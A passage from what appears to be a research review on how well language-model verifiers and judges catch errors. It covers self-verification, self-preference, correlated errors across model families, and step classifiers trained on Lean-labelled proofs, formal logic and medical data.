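Lu and colleagues compared base Qwen models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems better. This training lowered the gain from having a model check its own work and raised the gain from having it check the work of other model families, especially for Qwen3.

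Reasoning models may already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, most of the remaining errors are ones it can't. A second check by the same model then finds little, even if it has no bias in favour of its own work.

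Experiments with repeated self-improvement fit this explanation. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had base models check their own solutions and measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. When they retrained a model on the solutions it had accepted and repeated the process, this improvement fell to zero within a few rounds, whatever the model's capacity. The solutions also became less varied, which would leave the model less to choose from.

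In a single round on mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that models with more pretraining compute removed a larger share of their errors, while Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models gained almost nothing. Both findings can be true, because base models probably do little checking while they solve problems.

### Puzzles, school mathematics and recall

Verification helped more on Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics than on the knowledge questions. Checking a completed Sudoku requires only a quick look at each row, column and box, whereas solving it requires search. Checking an answer about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids requires the same fact as answering the question. According to Lu and colleagues, this result extends an earlier finding by Song and colleagues that models can improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall.

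Recall isn't the only obstacle, since verification helped about as little with the matrix problems, which require no facts, as with the knowledge questions. Lu and colleagues argue that this is because checking a matrix product means computing it again. Multiplying both sides by a random vector would be a quicker check, but a model may not use it. Verification may help mainly when the verifier can check an answer by a different method from the one that produced it. Otherwise, the verifier is more likely to repeat the solver's mistake.

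The answer format may matter as well, because two wrong answers match more often on the multiple-choice knowledge questions than on a Sudoku grid.

Models can often recognise a fact they can't recall, and further training can widen this gap. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and then on unrelated material. During the second stage, the models lost the ability to state the facts much faster than the ability to judge statements about them.

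### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A good judge may favour its own answers simply because they are more often correct. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures of self-preference mixed bias with real differences in quality.

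Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to test whether models' preferences for their own answers were justified. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on competition mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). On pairs where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B's preferences for its own answers were justified 97% of the time in mathematics. For large models on the other two sets, such preferences were justified 81% to 89% of the time.

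These figures are weak evidence of good judgement. A model that always chose its own answer would score 90% on this measure if that answer was correct in 90% of the pairs. Better solvers would then score higher even if they were no better at judging.

When its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. Better solvers were wrong less often, but in such cases they generally preferred their own answer at a higher rate. Errors in the answer key may account for some of these cases.

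A model may prefer its own wrong answer because it solves the problem again and gets the same wrong result, in which case it would accept that result from any source. This differs from favouring an answer because the model wrote it, but a verifier accepts the error either way.

Models showed these harmful preferences less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The reduction was proportionally larger in mathematics and code than on MMLU, as one would expect if longer checks help less with recall. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, had the lowest rates. They differ from the models that gave verdicts without reasoning, so their results reflect training as well as the length of the reasoning.

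Stronger evidence for shared blind spots comes from judges that assess other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

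where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. If two models are each 60% accurate on ten-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.38. If they actually agree 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.36.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions. This result would be expected if judges often solved the question themselves and compared their answer with the model's, but a preference for better answers can't explain it.

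### Errors that different model families share

Choosing a verifier from another developer avoids only some shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture each added about seven or eight percentage points, so most of the agreement had other causes.

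More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across developers. Errors in the answer key could contribute to this too.

A verifier can be much less useful when it shares the solver's errors. Suppose a solver and a verifier each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and the verifier accepts only answers that match its own. If their errors are independent, the verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and the accepted answers are 24 points more accurate than the solver's answers overall. Now suppose the verifier still answers 70% of all questions correctly, but only 40% of those the solver gets wrong, and repeats the solver's wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. It then accepts 83% of correct answers and 36% of incorrect ones, and the gain in accuracy falls to 14 points.

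Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are more doubtful than Lu and colleagues about the value of a different model family. They tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

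When both models have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces them to 6.3%. In one experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, shared false acceptances rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy therefore seems a better guide than family when choosing a verifier, at least for fixed claims. Errors may be more strongly shared when one of the models wrote the solution.

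Adding more verifiers doesn't remove errors they have in common. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula they were worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be differences in convention. Still, several verification chains from one backbone probably share even more of their errors.

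Models can also share errors about what is checkable. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models which conditions in a set of rules a fixed procedure could settle (such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months") and which needed judgement (such as "the disclosure is adequate"). When all four called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text, where they erred in different directions, but only 83% of the time on the rules for one AI credit agent.

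In the credit agent's rules, 24 of the 73 conditions needed judgement. Claude Opus, the most careful of the four models, wrongly called seven of them checkable, and the other three made the same seven mistakes. If the models had erred independently at their individual rates, all four would have shared only one or two mistakes. Rhodes suggests that field names such as "customer_consent_logged" make a condition look mechanical, even though the agent fills in that field itself. The sample is very small, and 20 of the 24 conditions need both a fixed check and judgement.

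### Classifier heads and their backbones

A step classifier might catch some errors that its backbone misses when giving a verdict in words. The classifier reads the backbone's internal activations directly, and these could contain signs of the error.

Gorbett and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained linear probes, about the simplest classifier heads possible, on the internal activity of 15 models and compared them with the same models' yes-or-no answers. After they matched how often each method labelled claims true, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their answers, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better only because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the answers (0.25).

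That comparison is between different backbones, but another of their experiments compares each probe with its own backbone, on the claims the backbone was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models were wrong on 39% of these claims, and for all 15 models the probe ranked true claims above false ones better than the model's own confidence did. A classifier head can therefore detect some errors that its backbone makes confidently. But these probes were trained on labelled claims from the same set, and a verifier moved to a new subject wouldn't have labelled claims from that subject. The models also answered without any reasoning.

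None of these studies tests whether a trained step classifier accepts the errors its own backbone makes. Lee and colleagues' four verifier designs would suit this test because they share a backbone. An experimenter could have the backbone answer each question several times, then sort other solvers' incorrect solutions by whether they reach the backbone's usual wrong answer. A verifier that tends to miss the backbone's errors would accept the matching solutions more often than the other incorrect ones. Comparing the four designs would show whether writing out the verification changes this tendency.

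Lee and colleagues' existing results hint that verifiers may accept the errors they would make themselves. Their verifiers' main backbone is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, and one of their solvers was Qwen2.5-7B. With that solver, the generative outcome verifier closed 35% of the gap between majority voting and the best possible score, compared with 44% to 53% for the other three small solvers. The outcome classifier closed 25%, compared with 26% to 38%. Both designs did worst with the solver most closely related to their backbone, but Qwen2.5-7B was also the strongest of the four, so its errors may simply have been harder to catch.

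## Experiments that change knowledge or checking skill alone

Training a small model to solve more mathematics problems did not improve its proof checking, but training the same model to check proofs improved it a lot. Skill at checking therefore doesn't simply follow from skill at solving. Knowledge still matters, because judges that can't answer a question grade answers to it poorly, and giving them a correct reference answer removes most of that weakness.

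Larger and newer models usually have both more checking skill and more knowledge, so separating the effects of the two takes an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for three such changes.

| Change | If checking is a general skill | If checking depends on the backbone's knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model to solve problems | Little effect on checking | Better checking |
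| Train the model to check solutions in one subject | Better checking in every subject | Better checking only where the backbone already knows the subject |
| Put the missing facts in the prompt | Little effect | Much better checking |

In practice, each change affects more than one thing. Training a model to solve problems may teach it to use what it already knows without adding knowledge, and a prompt that supplies facts may also reveal the answer.

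### Training to solve and training to check

*LeanPRM* makes the first two changes to the same model. Its training data comes from Claude models, which write proofs in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code for it. The Claude models don't receive Lean's output, so they can't repair their mistakes. Lean then checks the code, and the first step that fails and all the steps after it get the label "incorrect".

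Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is right, so a second model call reads the error message, tries once to fix the syntax, and classifies any remaining failure. The team discarded proofs whose first failure came only from the formal code. This left 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 step labels, produced without human labelling.

The verifier reads only the sentences. It writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the proof, so it is a generative step verifier. It learns by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so unlike ThinkPRM it doesn't copy a larger model's checks. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps it labels correct, $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect, and $V$ equal to 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if not. The reward is

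$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V$$

where $R_{\text{step}}$ is $R_c R_i$ for a faulty proof. For a sound proof, it is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6. Then $R_c$ is 1, $R_i$ is 0.5, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The reward would be only 0.3 if the verifier flagged all six steps, and 0 if it accepted them all. On a sound proof, flagging a single step reduces the reward from 1 to 0, because the verdict has to be "incorrect" if any step is flagged.

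The team trained three copies of Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm for 500 updates. One learned to check the Lean-labelled proofs, and another learned to check PRM800K's human-labelled solutions. The third practised solving 19,200 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers. The team then tested all three on four outside test sets and on 200 held-out Lean-labelled proofs, where a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. PRMBench contains specific types of error, and IMO-GradingBench contains olympiad proofs graded by people. All scores are percentages, but the measures differ between columns.

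| Qwen3-4B | Lean-labelled proofs | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained to check, PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained to check, Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Training the third copy to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its checking stayed the same on the Lean-labelled proofs and got slightly worse on the other sets. Lu and colleagues found that similar training made models more useful for checking the work of other model families, but they started from base models, which may have learned to reason at length during the training. Qwen3-4B could already reason at length before it was trained to solve these problems.

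The result is evidence against the idea that better solvers automatically become better checkers. It is weaker evidence against inherited knowledge, since training on a reward for final answers doesn't teach a model new theorems. Some of the gain in solving may come from learning to finish within the limit of 6,656 tokens. Teaching the model mathematics it doesn't know would be a better test.

Some of the gain from training on checking comes from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored 37.1% on Hard2Verify, where random guessing would give 50%, presumably because an answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake. Both trained verifiers learned the format, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the untrained model. The Lean-trained verifier scored 4 to 14 points higher than the other on four of the sets and 8 points lower on ProcessBench.

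ProcessBench has short solutions like those in PRM800K, and its more lenient labelling convention may explain why Lean training added only 0.6 points there. Still, each verifier did best on material like its own training data, an unlikely result if training mainly taught a general habit of careful checking.

The backbone's size also matters, up to a point. The same training on Lean labels raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on the Lean-labelled proofs from 22.7% to 54.0%, above the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's 45.7%. But on ProcessBench the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model scored only 34.9%, against 79.5% for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. So a weak model can learn the format and the labelling convention without becoming good at checking in general. After training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same on the Lean-labelled proofs (74.7%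 and 75.0%).

Better labelling hardly improved the choice of proofs. When choosing among 16 proofs of each IMO-GradingBench problem, the Lean-trained verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained verifier and 32.4% for random choice. With only 30 problems, the Lean-trained verifier's lead over random choice amounts to about one problem.

### How far to trust the Lean labels

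Every test in *LeanPRM* is mathematical, and some of its labels are doubtful. In one audit, Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps the pipeline had flagged, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of 30 to be sound for each of the two most common types of mathematical error. The team thinks these are mostly correct steps whose Lean code failed for formal reasons.

Doubtful labels also make another result hard to interpret. The team gave the 200 held-out proofs to GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26. The models could share blind spots, but bad labels alone could also explain this. At a rate of 13 in 30, about 43 of the held-out set's 100 faulty proofs would have a sound step labelled as the first error. The audit can't settle the question, because Opus 5 was both the auditor and one of the four models. If Opus 5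 can't detect a real error, the audit would count that step as sound too.

One of the 26 looks mislabeled. The theorem is that any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by which of the nine possible primes appear an odd number of times, which gives 512 patterns. Step 5 repeatedly removes two numbers with the same pattern, whose product is a square, until at most 512 numbers are left. The pipeline marks this step as the first error, but the argument is sound.

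The gap is in step 6, which counts square roots as if each pair had a different one. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 are both 16. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both marked step 6 as the first error, so they may well have been right. The Lean code for step 5 already counts roots instead of pairs, which may be why it failed. The label seems to describe the code rather than the sentence that the verifier reads.

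In another of the 26 cases, the proof stops before reaching its conclusion. By convention, the pipeline marks the last step of such a proof as wrong, but all four models accepted every step. A 4-billion-parameter verifier with longer training labelled 29.5% of the 26 proofs exactly, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model. The trained verifier may have learned the pipeline's conventions rather than how to find errors that the larger models miss.

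The team also didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the Lean-trained verifier's lead on olympiad proofs could come from training on proofs, whatever the source of the labels.

### Training on formal logic

Formal logic requires almost no knowledge of the world, so a verifier trained on it should learn little except how to check steps. Two teams have tried this, both with step classifiers.

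Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had small Llama and Qwen models write solutions in formal notation. They labelled the steps with Z3, which tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Z3 checks a step by testing the step's premises together with the negation of its conclusion. If they can't all be true, the step is valid.

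The training set, FoVer-40K, has 40,000 steps from logic problems and school mathematics, half of them wrong. After training, the classifiers judged or chose between solutions written in ordinary language. The table gives scores before and after training. The ProcessBench score is the percentage probability that the classifier ranks a correct step above a wrong one, so guessing would score 50. The other rows show the percentage of questions answered correctly when the classifier chose among seven solutions.

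| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Puzzles (schedules, shuffled objects, sorting words) | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

The classifiers improved clearly on mathematics, and the Llama classifier also improved on puzzles and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Only the task in the last row depends much on knowledge. It has about 250 questions, so the changes there amount to five questions lost and six gained. This fits a checking skill that carries over to new kinds of problem but doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

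In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, a program builds a valid chain of deductions and corrupts one step, for example by treating "either A or B but not both" as "A and B are both true or both false". It then recomputes the later steps from the corrupted one and checks that the corrupted step doesn't follow. A language model turns the chains into prose. The classifier scores each step by the probabilities of "true" and "false", without writing out a check of it.

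With 5,000 of these examples, a Llama-3.1-8B classifier's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0, and with 20,000 it reached 19.2, which is still a poor score. The starting score is also misleading, because the untrained Llama model ranked correct steps above wrong ones 67% of the time in Kamoi and colleagues' test. F1 depends on the cut-off between the two labels as well as on ranking, so some of the rise could come from a better cut-off.

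When choosing among eight solutions, the same Llama classifier raised accuracy on the non-mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro from 49.8% to 58.4%, and a Qwen classifier raised it from 40.9% to 45.8%. These gains are hard to reconcile with Kamoi and colleagues' near-zero result on the same questions. The paper that reports the gains also contains an error in its averages. It gives the Llama classifier an average of 59.1% over seven test sets, against 57.4% for majority voting, but its majority-voting figures for the individual sets average 60.9%.

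### From medical training to mathematics

In medicine, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*MedPRMBench*, 2026) trained a step classifier built on Qwen3-8B. The training data had 6,870 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted line of reasoning. Language models inserted the errors, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check, and 86 physicians reviewed the data.

The trained classifier scored an F1 of 55.3 on ProcessBench, up from 10.8 for the untrained backbone, although its verification training included no mathematics. It beat six of nine classifiers that other teams trained on mathematics.

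Medical training roughly tripled the share of mathematical errors the classifier found, even after accounting for the difference in cut-off. On PRMBench, the trained classifier accepted 97.8% of correct steps and found 24.7% of errors. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted the untrained model's cut-off to accept about the same share of correct steps, it found only 7.6% to 8.5% of errors, depending on the prompt.

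A classifier's gain from this training depended on its backbone. The medical score below is the average of the F1 scores for wrong steps and for correct steps.

| Backbone, after medical training | Medical score | F1 on ProcessBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 25.2 |

The three classifiers are equally good in medicine, but the Llama classifier is far behind in mathematics, where Qwen3 models are much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B. If the training had taught a checking skill that worked without knowledge of the subject, the three should have been closer in mathematics.

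The results in *LeanPRM* support this reading. Untrained Qwen3-8B, the medical classifier's backbone, scored 79.5 on ProcessBench when it could write out its reasoning, well above the classifier's 55.3. Medical training seems to have given the classifier access to some of the mathematical ability its backbone already had, without necessarily adding any.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The best mathematics-trained classifier found only 31.7% of the medical errors, while the medical one found 75.7%. Several of the mathematics-trained classifiers have backbones specialised in mathematics, so they probably had less medical knowledge. Training Qwen3-8B on PRM800K and testing it on the medical questions would be a fairer comparison.

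Even after medical training, the classifier was worst at detecting omissions and false facts. It found 97.5% of altered numbers but only 67.2% of false medical facts, 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisite steps. An altered number may contradict the patient's description, whereas spotting a false fact takes medical knowledge. Training can help with omissions, as adding examples of missing safety checks to the training data raised their detection by 20 points.

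Because the errors were artificial, these figures may overstate how well the classifier works on a solver's own mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues used it to weight votes among 64 real solutions to medical questions, it added only 0.2 to 1.1 points to majority voting. When it alone chose the best of the 64 solutions, it did worse than majority voting in five of six tests.

None of these experiments measures the backbone's ability to solve the test problems and holds it fixed. Zheng and colleagues could come close by having Qwen3-8B attempt the ProcessBench problems before its medical training. If the training improved error detection even on problems the backbone can't solve, that would be good evidence for a general skill. An experimenter could also use invented facts, as Davidson and colleagues did. One copy of a model could be taught the facts, a second could be taught verification in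 another subject, and a third could be taught both. All three would then check solutions that depend on the facts.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

The other approach is to leave the model unchanged and give it the knowledge it lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing set, after correcting 15 of its reference answers. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and people graded the answers as correct or incorrect, with the finance professionals grading the finance ones.

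Five of the models then graded the same answers, writing out their reasoning first. Each model graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the correct answer written by a person. The table shows how well its grades agreed with the human grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Results are separate for questions the model had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

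| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: correct reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own reference | Answered wrongly: correct reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
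| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a correct reference, the judges' grades were barely better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A correct reference raised average agreement on those questions from 0.12 to 0.65, slightly higher than on the questions they had answered correctly. The questions and graded answers stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the improvement. The extra text in the prompt can't explain it either, because giving the judges their own wrong answers as references helped little or not at all.

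This is strong evidence that the judges lacked knowledge they needed. But a reference answer contains the whole solution, not just the missing facts, so the judge only has to compare. In the cylinder problem, this would be like giving the verifier the answer, 6.3 m/s. Giving it only the fact that a rolling cylinder puts a third of its energy into spin would better test whether it can check a solution once it has the facts. In Bandyopadhyay's experiment, models judged their own answers poorly even when given all the facts, which suggests that facts alone may not be enough.

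The judges also relied on references that were wrong. For questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references so that they led to a wrong answer. Average agreement with the human graders fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with the correct one. Judges occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference. Agreement was 0.50 when the reference came from an unrelated question, no worse than with no reference, so the judges were misled by the plausibility of the wrong answers.

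All five judges date from 2024. Newer models can probably answer more of these questions, but they may have the same weakness on questions that are too hard for them.

### Letting the verifier look things up

A verifier in use won't have the correct answer, but it may be able to search for facts. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to choose the better of two long answers after searching Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature. The model compares whole answers, so it isn't a step verifier.

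Each training pair contains two answers that a language model wrote to the same question, one with a relevant document and one without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. The new model, OpenReward, was trained on 27,000 such pairs. RM-R1, an existing judge with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone, was trained on the same pairs without search. The table shows how often each model chose the answer written with the document. The models in the last three rows were not trained on these pairs.

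| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the 27,000 pairs | 68.0 (RM-R1) | 91.3 (OpenReward) |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 |

Search helped the prompted models by 2 to 9 points, but the two trained models differed by 23 points. Access to facts may therefore be of limited use until a model has learned when to search and how to use the results. When Hu and colleagues trained a variant without the reward for choosing the right search tool, it tended to skip searching and guess.

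The comparison between the trained models is confounded because RM-R1 had already been through other training. Search is also unusually powerful in this test because one answer in each pair was written from a document. A model that finds the document can pick the answer that matches it without working out whether either answer is correct.

The answer labeled as better may not always be better. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the answer written with the document only 33% of the time without search and 34% with search. A judge with no medical knowledge would choose that answer about half the time, so DeepSeek seems to have preferred something about the other answers, perhaps their style.

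There is less evidence for step verifiers. Med-PRM, a medical step verifier, was developed with retrieved documents. Zheng and colleagues found that it caught 83.8% of wrong steps but flagged so many correct ones that its overall score was 56.1, slightly below the 57.5 of Qwen3-8B with only a prompt. They didn't test Med-PRM without retrieval, so the result doesn't show whether looking up facts helped it.
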